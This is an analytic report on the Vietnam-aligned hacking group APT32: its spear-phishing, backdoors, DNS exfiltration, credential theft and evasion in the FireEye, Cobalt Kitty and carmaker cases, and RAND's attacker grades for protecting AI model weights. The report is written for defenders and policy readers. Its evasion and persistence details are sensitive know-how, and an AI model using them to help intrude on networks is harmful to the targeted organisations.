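# Economic espionage by Vietnam's APT32 and other regional state hacking groups

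## State hacking of companies and the terms used to describe it

APT32, also called OceanLotus, is a hacking group that has broken into companies, government offices and the computers of journalists and dissidents since about 2012. Researchers consider it aligned with the government of Vietnam, which says that it allows no cyberattacks of any kind. Many of its corporate victims are foreign firms with business in Vietnam, including BMW and Hyundai, according to press accounts. AI developers have reason to care because their most valuable product, a model's weights, is a file of numbers learned in training. The weights can be stolen like any other data, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Discussion of who might steal them tends to start with the best-known state hackers. When the American security company FireEye gave APT32 its name in May 2017, Nick Carr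 of Mandiant, its incident-response arm, warned that state espionage was no longer limited to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea, according to SecurityWeek's *APT32*, a trade-press account of the findings.

### How an intrusion runs

The American non-profit MITRE keeps a public catalogue of hacking groups and their techniques. Its entry *APT32* (2017) combines findings from many investigations, so no single victim necessarily faced every technique it lists. The techniques still follow the same order as most spying on companies.

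Intruders usually get in through spear-phishing, which means sending a chosen victim a deceptive message to make them run malware or give up a password. Mandiant describes one such message that APT32 sent to China's Ministry of Emergency Management in January 2020. The subject line described it as a report on bids for office equipment, and a link in the message contained the recipient's address so that the senders would know if anyone opened it. The group has also planted malicious code in websites that its targets visit. In a supply-chain compromise, intruders reach victims indirectly by tampering with software, updates or a service provider that the victims trust. The Hacker News (2026) reported that APT32 did this from October 2025 with a program popular among Vietnamese stock investors. Intruders can also use a zero-day, a software flaw that they exploit before its maker has issued a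 fix, but they have little need for one if an employee will open a malicious attachment.

The intruders next establish a foothold. The first malicious program to run often does little except download a backdoor, which is malware that gives an intruder lasting remote access to a computer. APT32 has its own backdoors and also uses Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for authorized security testing that intruders often misuse as a backdoor. The group has disguised Cobalt Strike as an installer for the Flash player. Scheduled tasks start the backdoor again if the computer is restarted. The backdoor then connects to a command-and-control server, which the intruders use to send orders to their malware and receive stolen data.

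The first computer that hackers infect rarely holds the data they want, so they spread to others in the same network. This is called lateral movement, and it depends largely on passwords. APT32 has used Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords and similar credentials from a Windows computer's memory. It has also logged in to other machines using the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, without learning the password itself. In addition, it has taken over the console that administrators use to distribute McAfee's security software and used it to send out malware as a routine installation.

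Hackers collect and remove data quietly. MITRE lists backdoors that can survey a machine's files, compress and encrypt data, and send it out over the existing connection to the command-and-control server. One can hide data in DNS lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numerical address, and companies cannot simply turn these off. Mandiant found that APT32 regularly deleted selected entries from its victims' event logs. With such gaps, investigators can more easily establish that intruders were inside a company than which files they took.

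### From separate intrusions to a named group

Investigators record the malware, servers and working habits from each intrusion. They group two intrusions into one cluster when both share something that an outsider could not easily have obtained. A shared custom backdoor is good evidence of a link, but shared use of Cobalt Strike is poor evidence because so many unrelated intruders have it. FireEye defined APT32 in this way. Its investigations at several companies with interests in Vietnam let it link twelve earlier intrusions and merge four clusters it had previously kept separate. According to SecurityWeek, FireEye relied heavily on the group's own family of backdoors to connect them.

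Other companies built their clusters from different evidence. Each relies on its telemetry, the data it collects from its customers' machines, so it cannot see an attack on a firm that never bought its product. The clusters overlap but do not quite match, and each company tends to keep its own label. MITRE therefore lists OceanLotus, SeaLotus, APT-C-00, Canvas Cyclone and BISMUTH as names for APT32 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). Sources also date the group's first activity differently. The Hacker News gives 2012, FireEye said it had been active since at least 2013, and MITRE says since at least 2014.

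A cluster groups intrusions that probably share the same operators. Attribution is a judgment, made with a stated confidence, about who carried out an intrusion and for whom. FireEye cautiously described the operations as "aligned with Vietnamese state interests". Carr told Reuters that it was impossible to identify or locate the hackers precisely, or to confirm that they worked for the government, but he argued that the information they sought would be of very little use to anyone else. Nine years later, the Slovak security company ESET (2026) still used the term "Vietnam-aligned".

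"State-aligned" describes hackers who act in a government's interest, whether or not anyone has proved that the government directs them. "State-directed" means that a government office picks the targets and receives the stolen files. A ministry unit, a contractor working to order, and a private group that steals files before looking for a government buyer could all leave the same malware on the same server. Telling them apart requires evidence about people and money, which a victim's computers seldom hold.

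Doan (2025) is bolder, concluding in *Analyzing OceanLotus (APT32)* that the group is state-sponsored, partly because of its targets and partly because of its skill. The targets are the stronger evidence, since it is hard to think of anyone besides the Vietnamese government who would want to watch all of Vietnamese bloggers, foreign investors and Philippine officials. The group's skill is weaker evidence because much of the toolkit Doan describes consists of customized versions of Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike, which criminals can also customize.

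### Four uses for the same stolen files

Economic espionage is spying by or for a state to gain an economic advantage, and it includes the theft of negotiating positions and investment plans as well as technology. Industrial IP theft is a narrower term for stealing designs, processes, source code or other trade secrets so that a competitor can use them. Many intrusions into companies are economic espionage but not industrial IP theft, and some are neither.

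Norvik, a fictional Danish company, makes electric scooters, rents them out in Hanoi through a phone app, and wants to build a factory near Haiphong. One of its file servers holds the drawings for its battery, the settings of the machines that weld it, and a spreadsheet with the tax break Norvik hopes for and the worst terms it would accept. It also stores the trip records of every rider, including a blogger who criticizes the government, and a ledger of payments to a local agent who obtained a land permit unusually fast.

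A Vietnamese scooter maker would want the battery drawings, and if intruders took them for that firm, the theft would be industrial IP theft. Officials negotiating with Norvik would want the spreadsheet, and taking it would also be economic espionage, although it couldn't be used to make a product. The security police would want the blogger's trips, and would be using Norvik only as a source of data on a person. Anti-corruption investigators would want the ledger, which in many countries they could have obtained with a court order.

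Intruders who copied the whole server would leave the same traces whatever their purpose. The folders they opened might reveal that purpose, if the logs survive. So might later events, such as a similar battery appearing in a rival's scooter or an official never offering more than Norvik's minimum. Each of these can have an innocent explanation. The purpose also doesn't have to be fixed at the time of the theft, since an agency that copied the server because of the blogger can still pass on the battery drawings.

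Published reports on APT32 repeatedly raise this difficulty. The victims that FireEye described in 2017 included a European corporation about to build a factory in Vietnam and a hospitality developer planning to expand there. Both cases fit spying for an advantage in negotiations at least as well as technology theft, and a hospitality developer has few designs worth stealing. Carr added that some of the intrusions seemed intended to check whether the victims complied with national regulations. Doan cites Amnesty International's finding that the group sent spyware to Vietnamese activists between 2018 and 2020. According to ESET, the group's recent spying inside Vietnam seems to align with the authorities' anti-corruption campaign.

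### The G20 commitment of 2015

Governments have made a joint promise about only some state hacking of companies. In Antalya in November 2015, the leaders of the G20 (2015), the forum of the largest economies, affirmed that no country should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". A White House (2015) fact sheet describes the text as building on an agreement Presidents Obama and Xi reached that September.

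The commitment covers trade secrets and "other confidential business information", which includes Norvik's spreadsheet as well as the battery drawings, but it prohibits only theft with commercial intent. Stealing the drawings for a rival scooter maker is a clear breach. Stealing the spreadsheet so that the treasury can limit a tax break probably is not, unless the real beneficiary is a state-owned firm negotiating with Norvik. The commitment does not cover the blogger's trips or the ledger, although the same paragraph of the communiqué asks states to respect freedom from arbitrary interference with privacy. Intent is the hardest element for outsiders to establish, so a government accused of a breach can nearly always claim another purpose. The communiqué contains no penalty and no procedure for judging such a claim.

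Turkey, which held the G20 presidency that year and hosted the summit, is a member, as are China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. Vietnam, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea are not, so their leaders made no such promise at Antalya. The promise does not seem to have solved the problem even among members. A later briefing note for a G20 summit, *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations’ prosperity*, concludes that the threat is more significant than ever.

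### Model weights and RAND's grades of attacker

The usual terms for describing who might steal an AI model come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND. The report focuses on weights because they contain the result of everything expensive about training. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024.

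The size of model weights also makes their theft easier to notice or slow down than the theft of a document. RAND assumes that a frontier model takes up terabytes. Hackers can feasibly smuggle out a spreadsheet through DNS lookups, but each lookup carries at most about 250 characters, so one terabyte would take about four billion lookups.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the know-how behind AI models. A researcher can give away some of this know-how in a short conversation, but it is useful only to a thief with the computing power, data and engineers to train a model. A state short of all three would gain more from stolen model weights.

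A threat model is an explicit statement of which attackers a developer expects, what they want and what they can do. RAND defines five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, to describe what attackers can do. The staff, time and budget figures for each level apply to one operation against one target.

| Level | RAND's title | Staff | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
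| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
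| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from varied professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

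RAND treats the levels as thresholds on a continuum and their titles as illustrations, with the definitions taking precedence. In June 2024 it made minor revisions to the acknowledgments and formatting and added material to an appendix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five definitions unchanged in July 2026.

Each OC level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can likely thwart OC3 operations, one at SL4 can likely thwart most OC4 operations, and so on. The 2026 report splits the scale into weight security levels and insight security levels, because a company may reasonably guard its weights more heavily than its know-how. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has begun to develop the top level into a standard for AI data centers.

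A mid-tier state can run lasting, targeted intrusions abroad but lacks the scale and reach of the leading cyber powers. The term is not part of RAND's scale, which grades operations rather than countries, and one country can mount operations of several grades. An OC3 operation can reasonably be read as ten people working for six months, or five person-years, while an OC4 operation can take a hundred person-years. A mid-tier agency that assigned thirty people to one company for a year would fall between the two. Because RAND defines each grade by its upper limit ("less capable than or comparable to"), that operation would count as OC4, though a modest example of it. RAND's own illustrations support this classification, since they place many foreign intelligence agencies in OC4. Mid-tier states therefore probably do much of their work at OC3 and their most determined work in the lower part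 of OC4.

The difference is large for a defender. RAND counts eight methods of attack that are likely infeasible for anyone up to OC3 but likely feasible at OC4 or OC5, and a company secured to SL3 need not have prepared for any of them. A grade based on known operations is also best read as a minimum, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The resources needed for an operation may be falling as well. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make adversaries with fewer resources more capable. If that is right, thirty people will soon be able to do what RAND thought in 2024 would take a hundred.

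## What investigators found inside companies that APT32 had entered

In May 2017, two American security companies released the fullest public accounts of what APT32 did to companies in its early years. FireEye's report of May 14 covers many victims briefly. Cybereason (2017) announced on May 24 that it had watched the group at work inside one company's network.

### The companies in FireEye's report

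Mandiant's consultants were already investigating intrusions at several corporations with business in Vietnam when APT32 targeted more of FireEye's clients. In March 2017 FireEye had its incident responders, analysts and engineers work together to protect all of its clients from the group. Over the following weeks they found victims they had not known about and collected enough technical evidence to link twelve earlier intrusions. FireEye's table of attacks on private companies has nine entries.

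| Industry | Country | Year | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Germany | 2014 | WINDSHIELD |
| Network security | Vietnam | 2014 | WINDSHIELD |
| Media | Vietnam | 2015 | WINDSHIELD |
| Media | Vietnam | 2016 | WINDSHIELD |
| Banking | Vietnam | 2016 | WINDSHIELD |
| Hospitality | China | 2016 | WINDSHIELD |
| Technology infrastructure | Philippines | 2016 | WINDSHIELD |
| Consumer products | Philippines | 2016 | WINDSHIELD, KOMPROGO, SOUNDBITE, Cobalt Strike |
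| Consumer products | United States | 2016 | WINDSHIELD, PHOREAL, SOUNDBITE, Cobalt Strike |

The names in capitals are FireEye's labels for the group's own backdoors. WINDSHIELD appears in all nine rows and Cobalt Strike in only two, partly because FireEye relied on the custom backdoors to decide which intrusions belonged together. It would have struggled to recognize an intrusion in which APT32 used only Cobalt Strike, so the list probably leaves some out.

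Where Cobalt Strike appears, the intruders had also installed three of their own backdoors. Cobalt Strike may have been a backup, since FireEye found that most of the group's phishing documents set up two scheduled tasks, one to run a custom backdoor and one to run a commercially available backdoor as a backup. A defender who found only one task would have left the intruders a way back in. In one document, the tasks ran every 30 and every 50 minutes, and the second had a false creation date.

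The country column seems to show where the corporation is based rather than where its computers are. Bloomberg described the two consumer-products victims as Vietnam-based subsidiaries of American and Philippine corporations. Carr, the report's author, said that most of the machines the group first compromised were in Southeast Asia, according to CyberScoop's *This hacking group with suspected ties to the Vietnamese government is wreaking havoc*. A multinational could therefore be a victim even if no one attacked its headquarters.

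The German manufacturer is almost certainly the European corporation that was about to build a factory in Vietnam, much like the fictional Norvik. According to NDTV, Carr told reporters that "one would suspect the timing isn't coincidental" and that the government had an unfair advantage. He also told TechCrunch that many of the intrusions appeared to coincide with the victims' dealings with the Vietnamese government on regulatory matters. Hamilton's *New Report Alleges Cyber Espionage is Aligned with Vietnamese State Interests* repeats this claim.

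FireEye found that the foreign companies all had business in Vietnam. This pattern is real evidence even if FireEye started from clients with business there, because it grouped the intrusions by malware, and the same malware could have turned up at companies with no connection to the country. On its own, though, the evidence is weak, since many multinationals do some business in Vietnam. The timing of the intrusions would be much better evidence, but FireEye published only the year of each one, and a large company deals with regulators for much of the year anyway. Outsiders therefore can't tell how striking the coincidences between intrusions and regulatory dealings were.

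The number of victims is slightly uncertain. *Hackers 'aligned' with Vietnam government attacked international firms and media* (Dissent, 2017) reproduced a TechCrunch summary that counted at least ten attacks and included the UK among the countries, but the nine rows above include no British company. Bloomberg's list of cases includes a 2017 attack on the Vietnamese offices of a global consulting firm, which is also missing from the table. Dark Reading's *New Threat Research Shows Vietnam a Rising Force in Cyberespionage* (2017) quotes a sentence, missing from later copies of the report, about consulting firms with possible connections to foreign investors. The simplest explanation is that FireEye removed one case, a consulting firm it had listed as British, soon after publication. A consulting firm would be an efficient target for anyone interested in foreign investors because it holds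 many clients' plans.

### Three possible uses for the access

FireEye wrote that the access could serve as a platform for law enforcement, intellectual property theft or anticorruption measures, any of which could erode a victim's competitive advantage. It said the motive varied from one company to another and "in some cases was unknown", and it did not assign a motive to each row of its table. It also did not claim to have traced stolen designs to a Vietnamese competitor.

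Carr's interviews focus more on the two uses unrelated to copying products. Slashdot's *Hackers Aligned With Vietnam Government Are Attacking Foreign Companies* quotes him calling the apparent checks on victims' compliance with regulations "a significant departure" from the large-scale theft of intellectual property associated with Chinese groups. Carr also said the intruders took personnel records from several victims. Such records would help an official find out who works for a foreign company and who might talk.

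The industries in the table support the same conclusion. Two of the nine victims were media companies, one was a bank and one was in hospitality, and none of these is an obvious source of product designs. The other five may well have had technology worth stealing. But intruders could also plausibly have targeted two of them, the network security company and the technology infrastructure company, to reach their customers or learn what defenses those customers have.

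There is still some evidence of industrial IP theft. CyberScoop lists trade secrets among the material the group stole, along with logs of confidential conversations and scheduling plans, but does not connect the trade secrets to a particular victim. The conversations and plans would be more useful to a negotiator or an investigator than to a manufacturer.

FireEye's findings alone are too weak to show that APT32 steals technology, though later reports have often described the group that way. A claim that it broke into a particular company to help a Vietnamese rival, as some observers have said of the automakers, needs evidence from that case showing which files the intruders opened or who had the information afterwards. In 2025 Doan, who is confident that the Vietnamese state sponsors the group, still called its reasons for choosing specific targets nebulous. Vietnamese officials dismissed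 FireEye's findings as "groundless", according to CyberScoop.

### Operation Cobalt Kitty

A global corporation in Asia suspected that someone had broken into its network but could not find the source, so it called in Cybereason. Cybereason's analysts found that the intruders had been there for at least a year. The analysts first spotted one of the group's backdoors in December 2016, shortly after exposing its original tools, so the intrusion probably began no later than the end of 2015. Cybereason's *Operation Cobalt Kitty* outlines the case in four phases, and Dahan (2017), under the same title, adds a long technical description.

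The intruders chose their first targets carefully and eventually broke into the computers of vice presidents, senior directors and other important staff in the operational departments. One phishing message looked like a job application and linked to a fake Flash Player installer. Others had Word documents attached that were made to look like a CV or a letter of complaint. These documents contained macros, small programs inside an Office file, which set up two scheduled tasks that downloaded more malware disguised as pictures.

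In the first phase most of this malware ran only in memory. PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, fetched it from the intruders' servers and ran it without saving it as an ordinary program. This left little on the disk for antivirus software or, later, investigators to find. Malware in memory disappears when a computer restarts, so the intruders also saved small scripts to the disk to fetch it again, and gave them names that suggested Java or Microsoft updates. The scripts usually fetched a program called Cobalt Strike. The intruders disguised its traffic as visits to services such as Amazon or Google Safe Browsing, using templates that anyone could download.

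Cybereason warned the company, which then blocked PowerShell. In less than 48 hours the intruders had begun to replace nearly everything they were using with two custom backdoors, which Dahan calls Denis and Goopy. Both exploited the way some trusted programs load a component by its file name without checking that it is genuine. The intruders supplied a fake component, and software from Microsoft, Google or Kaspersky then ran their code. Windows Search suited them particularly well because it looks for a component that Windows does not normally include, starts automatically and runs with the highest privileges on the machine. Dahan reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Google in April 2017.

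Denis hid its communications in DNS lookups. It sent the lookups to the public DNS servers of Google and OpenDNS, which few companies block, and those servers passed them on to machines that the intruders controlled. Someone checking only the destination of the traffic would have seen a well-known service. The intruders used this channel both to send commands and to steal data.

In the third phase they added a backdoor inside Outlook on a handful of top managers' machines, each of which already had at least one other backdoor. The Outlook backdoor searched the inbox for messages that contained a hidden marker, carried out the instructions in them, and mailed the results to a Gmail account as attachments. It then deleted both the incoming and outgoing messages. Dahan found no earlier report of a hacking group using such a backdoor, although the idea appeared in a US National Security Agency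 paper from 2000.

The intruders were also spreading through the network with stolen passwords. Their main tool was Mimikatz. Antivirus products easily recognize its original form, so the intruders used at least 14 altered versions. They obtained the account of a domain administrator, who can manage the computers of a whole organization, and used it to infect other machines in bulk. Dahan counts more than 35 compromised machines, including the Active Directory server, which holds a company's user accounts and checks its logins. Cybereason's outline gives a count of more than 40 and also lists file servers, a database server and a web application server. Both counts understate the intruders' reach, because they controlled the Active Directory server and could probably have logged in almost anywhere in the network.

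The company's IT department responded by ordering frequent password resets. After four weeks without visible activity, the intruders returned with a tool that attached itself to the part of Windows that handles password changes and copied each new password to a file. They had adapted it from code published on GitHub. Another public tool let them run PowerShell scripts even though the company had blocked PowerShell. The analysts discovered that the intruders were using one of the company's own servers as their main base and kept their tools there in a shared folder.

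Dahan is less precise about what the intruders took. He writes that they wanted specific documents, and their commands show that they tried to take files containing trade secrets and other proprietary information from particular departments. One recorded command copied a spreadsheet from an employee's desktop, and Dahan states that the intruders used the Outlook backdoor to steal sensitive company data. He does not identify the departments or documents, or say how much data left the network.

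This is still better evidence of interest in trade secrets than anything in FireEye's table, but it has no public connection to Vietnam's economy. Cybereason would not name the company or its industry, and told SecurityWeek (*How APT32 Hacked a Global Asian Firm With Persistence*) only that the attackers were targeting a global corporation in Asia. The company may have been competing with a Vietnamese firm or negotiating with a ministry in Hanoi. Cobalt Kitty's motive is fairly clear, but the motives in the FireEye cases, which do have a clear connection to Vietnam, are uncertain. Together they still do not make a single well-documented case of theft for Vietnamese industry.

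The link between Cobalt Kitty and APT32 is firmer. The intruders used several internet domains that also appear in FireEye's report, and they reused file names and habits from earlier APT32 campaigns. Some of the same servers turned up in attacks on Vietnamese speakers. Cybereason was more cautious about who sponsored the group, concluding that no public evidence could then confirm that it belonged to a nation-state. The intruders worked mostly between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. and seldom at weekends. Dahan took this as a sign of an institution, possibly a state, though a private contractor would keep similar hours.

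### How skilled the intruders were

Carr told CyberScoop that "their capabilities surprised us", and the group's techniques impressed him at every stage. The intruders got in, however, by persuading employees to open documents and links, and neither investigation reported that they had needed a zero-day. The fake components used in Cobalt Kitty helped them stay hidden once they controlled a machine. The weakness in Google's updater had been public since 2014.

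Most of the tools were public too. Cybereason counted six that the group had built itself, and some of those borrowed heavily from published code. FireEye found the group tracking its phishing messages with email software designed for sales teams. CyberScoop later quoted Carr calling APT32 "the world's least-authorized red team". A red team is a group that a company hires to test its defenses by attacking them. Dahan thinks the preference for public tools was deliberate, because a tool that anyone can download reveals little about who used it. Cybereason adds that public tools are expendable. The intruders in Cobalt Kitty used their own backdoors only after losing access to PowerShell, and they put some effort into getting it back.

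The group was good at altering these tools. Cybereason recovered more than 80 pieces of malware, only two of which were in security companies' malware databases at the time of the attack. The company's existing security products had missed them all. The custom backdoors also show that the group had capable programmers. They were compiling new versions of Denis during the intrusion, and they padded Goopy to between 30 and 55 megabytes, probably because some security products skip large files. Cybereason reasonably infers from the 48-hour changeover that the group had prepared for discovery.

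APT32 was much less careful about some other things. In the first two phases, it ran Mimikatz with instructions that were visible in each machine's command log, which Dahan writes made the tool very easy to detect. The group later fixed this. One of its fake Google files was named "Geogle Update". It also used the same servers against different victims, which helped investigators connect its campaigns.

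Each DNS lookup carries so little data that removing ten megabytes of documents takes at least 40,000 of them. A company that counted the lookups from each computer would have had a good chance of noticing. Other signs could be spotted without recognizing the malware. Word documents were creating scheduled tasks, and the Windows search service was starting an unrelated network utility that then sent DNS lookups. Someone had also changed Outlook's security settings so that macros would run without a warning. Ordinary monitoring of what programs do could have exposed the intrusion much earlier than a year after it began.

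Two of the company's countermeasures failed. Blocking PowerShell was sensible and deprived the intruders of most of their first set of tools, but they were still in the network and had time to find a way around the block. Resetting passwords gives intruders the new ones if they control the machines that process the changes. Defenders have to find all the compromised machines and cut them off before a reset can do much good, which is hard when the intruders have two or three backdoors on the same computer.

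Dahan argues that running several such campaigns at once requires money and a large team. For Cobalt Kitty alone, the techniques seem within reach of RAND's OC3 category, which allows for ten experienced professionals. The intruders stayed longer than the several months in that definition, but a year-long stay does not require ten people working full time. Upper OC3 is probably a fair grade for what Cybereason saw, and lower OC4 is possible if the team was as large as Dahan supposes. The group's main strength was patience. It kept returning with new versions of familiar tools after pauses of 48 hours to four weeks.

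### The limits of these investigations

Both investigations started with companies that could pay for them. FireEye's data came from its clients' systems and its own network of internet sensors. Carr said it was difficult to get network monitoring equipment through customs into the country, but that FireEye had software it could use instead. Small Vietnamese companies with no foreign security contractor are unlikely to appear in such data. The table is therefore a poor guide to how APT32 divides its effort between foreign and domestic victims, or between industries.

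Security companies also have products to sell, and a formidable intruder makes the company that caught it look better. Cybereason announced Cobalt Kitty in a press release that ended with a list of its awards, and emphasized in its account that the victim's other security products had missed the attack. This incentive is no reason to distrust the technical details, since Dahan published enough of them for other researchers to compare with their own. But those researchers could not check the claims about what the intruders wanted and how much they took, because only Cybereason and its client could see the evidence.

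The victims' anonymity is a bigger problem than the sales motive. If the German manufacturer were named, someone could look up when it was negotiating with Vietnamese officials, what terms it received and whether a local competitor later sold a similar product. Without the name, readers can't check Carr's suspicion about the timing. A company has good reasons to stay anonymous. Disclosure could hurt its share price, and it may still need permits from the government it suspects.

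Investigators know least about what happened to the files after they were stolen, because they can seldom follow data beyond the intruders' server. The one partial exception doesn't fit any of FireEye's three uses. Insurance Journal's *Vietnam-Linked Hackers Steal Intellectual Property from Competitors* (2019) reported, despite its headline, that FireEye had seen APT32 collect information on a corporation doing business in Vietnam and then leak selected parts to turn public opinion against it. Carr declined to name the corporation or give further details.

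## The BMW, Hyundai and Toyota intrusions in press reports and official warnings

FireEye and Cybereason did not name their clients, but journalists have named several carmakers that APT32 allegedly attacked in 2019. Outsiders can therefore compare those attacks with the companies' business in Vietnam at the time. However, the technical evidence is much thinner than for Cobalt Kitty. The press accounts describe hardly any malware and rely heavily on anonymous sources.

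### BMW

Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), Bavaria's public broadcaster, broke the story on December 5, 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *BMW and Hyundai targeted by APT32 hacking group* (2019). BR reported that the hackers had entered BMW's network that spring. According to a summary in Automobilwoche, a German trade paper, they set up a website that appeared to belong to BMW's branch in Thailand, used it to get malware onto a BMW computer, and spread from there to other machines.

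BMW's security team noticed the hackers after finding Cobalt Strike on a company computer, according to Diễn Đàn's *BMW infiltrated by hackers hunting for automotive trade secrets*, a repost of a BleepingComputer article. The team let the hackers continue for months, probably to learn who they were, how many machines they controlled and what data they wanted. It then took the compromised computers off the network. ZDNet's *BMW and Hyundai hacked by Vietnamese hackers, report claims* dates this to the end of November, and Infosecurity Magazine dates it to early December. Both can be right, because BR wrote that it happened "last weekend", which ran from Saturday, November 30 to Sunday, December 1.

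Watching the intruders was a reasonable choice because BMW's team could list the compromised machines first and then disconnect them together. The victim in Cobalt Kitty had acted before finding all of its compromised machines, and the group soon returned. The risk was that the hackers might take something valuable in the meantime. The team also could not watch what the hackers did before it discovered them, and the press accounts do not give the length of that period.

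An unnamed IT security expert told BR that no sensitive data had leaked and that the hackers had not reached BMW's central data center in Munich. Barth's *Reputed Vietnamese APT group hacks BMW, Hyundai* and Engadget's *Hackers targeted BMW, Hyundai in hunt for trade secrets* (2019) both attribute the claim to this expert. BMW declined to comment, giving BR only a general statement that its "structures and processes" reduce the risk of unauthorized access and help it detect incidents quickly. Some outlets misattributed the expert's claim when they repeated the story. TechNadu's *Vietnamese Hackers ‘APT32’ Hacked Hyundai and BMW*, for example, credits BMW with the claim that no data leaked.

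The expert may well be right, since a team that watches intruders for months should have a good idea of what they copied. But readers don't know who the expert was, whether the expert had seen BMW's logs, or what counted as sensitive. A list of suppliers' prices might not have counted, for example, though it would be useful to a negotiator.

The hackers' purpose is less certain than many of the headlines suggest. Security Affairs wrote that they aimed to steal automotive trade secrets. *Targeting of BMW and Hyundai* (2019), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of state cyber operations, gives the same aim without further evidence. No account identifies a file the hackers opened or a word they searched for. BMW's security team probably has that information, and it would be better evidence of APT32's interest in technology than anything the press has reported.

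The attribution to APT32 also rests on unpublished evidence. Diễn Đàn's repost says that the hackers' tools and methods pointed to the group, but the only tool it names is Cobalt Strike, which many unrelated intruders use. According to Automobilwoche, BR reported strong indications that the hackers worked for the Vietnamese state. The attribution is plausible because other researchers saw APT32 targeting carmakers in the same months, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check Dahan's work on Cobalt Kitty. Nothing described in the accounts of the BMW intrusion required more skill than RAND's OC3 level.

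### Hyundai

It is unclear whether the hackers got into Hyundai's network. ZDNet reported that they had. Infosecurity Magazine first wrote that the attacks had compromised both BMW's and Hyundai's networks, but later in the same article wrote that Hyundai's was "apparently also targeted". Automobilwoche, which did not need to translate the original German reporting, wrote that Hyundai was also said to have been targeted.

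Translation may explain some of the disagreement. Nexus Decode's *BMW and Hyundai Networks Compromised by Vietnamese Hackers* (2019) and Security Affairs both quote a clumsy English version of BR's report, in which the hackers "had it apart" on Hyundai. This looks like a literal translation of a German idiom meaning to have one's sights set on something. If so, BR's sentence described Hyundai only as a target, without claiming that anyone had broken in.

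Barth adds that the hackers made a fake website impersonating Hyundai. Hyundai did not answer BR's questions. Sebenius (2019) reported in the Bloomberg article *Vietnam-linked Hacking Group Targets Toyota, Other Companies* that a Hyundai representative would not comment on whether APT32 had targeted the company and said only that it detects and responds to security events promptly. The evidence supports an attempt on Hyundai but doesn't establish a theft, and the press has reported nothing about what the hackers might have taken.

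### Toyota

Toyota companies in several countries reported attacks in early 2019, and press accounts tend to merge them. Toyota Australia disclosed the first in February. According to Kovacs, in *BMW, Hyundai Targeted by Vietnamese Cyberspies*, the company said that the attack had disrupted some IT systems but that the hackers had not accessed employee or customer data. ZDNet reported that Toyota's Japanese and Vietnamese companies disclosed similar breaches some weeks later. Toyota spokesman Brian Lyons gave Bloomberg a slightly different list, saying that in March Toyota had discovered attacks in Vietnam, in Thailand and, through its subsidiary Toyota Tokyo Sales Holdings, in Japan.

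The largest figure reported for these intrusions comes from the Japanese breach, which Barth says compromised 3.1 million items of data on Toyota and Lexus customers. Diễn Đàn's repost instead describes the personal information of about 3.1 million customers as "exposed and potentially leaked". These counts differ in meaning because one customer can account for several items. Exposure means only that the intruders could have reached the data, and they may not have copied it.

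The strength of the evidence against APT32 varies by incident. For Australia, Kovacs calls the group the primary suspect but gives no evidence. For Japan, according to Diễn Đàn's repost, some security experts thought APT32 "might" have been responsible. The best evidence comes from a Toyota official who confirmed to Bloomberg that APT32 was behind the attacks discovered in March. This official was presumably in a position to know, but spoke anonymously and gave no published reasons. Lyons confirmed the attacks on the record without naming the attackers. APT32 was therefore probably behind the March incidents, but is only a suspect in the Australian one.

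Even with a firm attribution, the Japanese breach would be poor evidence of industrial IP theft. A sales company's customer records show who bought a car, which would not help a rival design or build one. A rival could use the records for marketing, but VinFast, the Vietnamese company in most theories about these attacks, had not yet delivered a car and would have gained very little from a list of Japanese Lexus owners. An intelligence service might want to look up particular people in the records. The intruders may also have had no interest in the customers and have been looking for a way into other parts of Toyota.

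### Warnings to the car industry

The first public warnings came in spring 2019, well before BR's report. FireEye's Nick Carr said that APT32 had sent malicious messages to five to ten automotive organizations since February, according to CyberScoop's *Vietnam’s premier hacking group ramps up targeting of global car companies*. He would not say whether any had worked. Tom Bonner of BlackBerry Cylance, another security company, had also seen the group targeting more multinational carmakers.

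FireEye assessed "with moderate confidence" that the activity supported the Vietnamese government's stated goals for making vehicles and car parts domestically. This went further than its 2017 report, which did not assign a motive to each attack. Carr said that targeting a whole industry was a little uncommon for APT32. The campaign's breadth is one of the better reasons to suspect an industrial motive, because a ministry setting policy for the whole sector might need to target ten carmakers and suppliers, but a regulator checking up on one foreign investor would not.

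Germany's car industry association, the VDA, e-mailed its members that summer about possible cyberattacks on German car companies, according to Barth. TechNadu reported that the association warned about Chinese hackers as well as APT32. Automobilwoche reported that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), had also warned about APT32. The BfV told BR that OceanLotus had already become important and that people should watch its development, according to the translation that Nexus Decode quotes.

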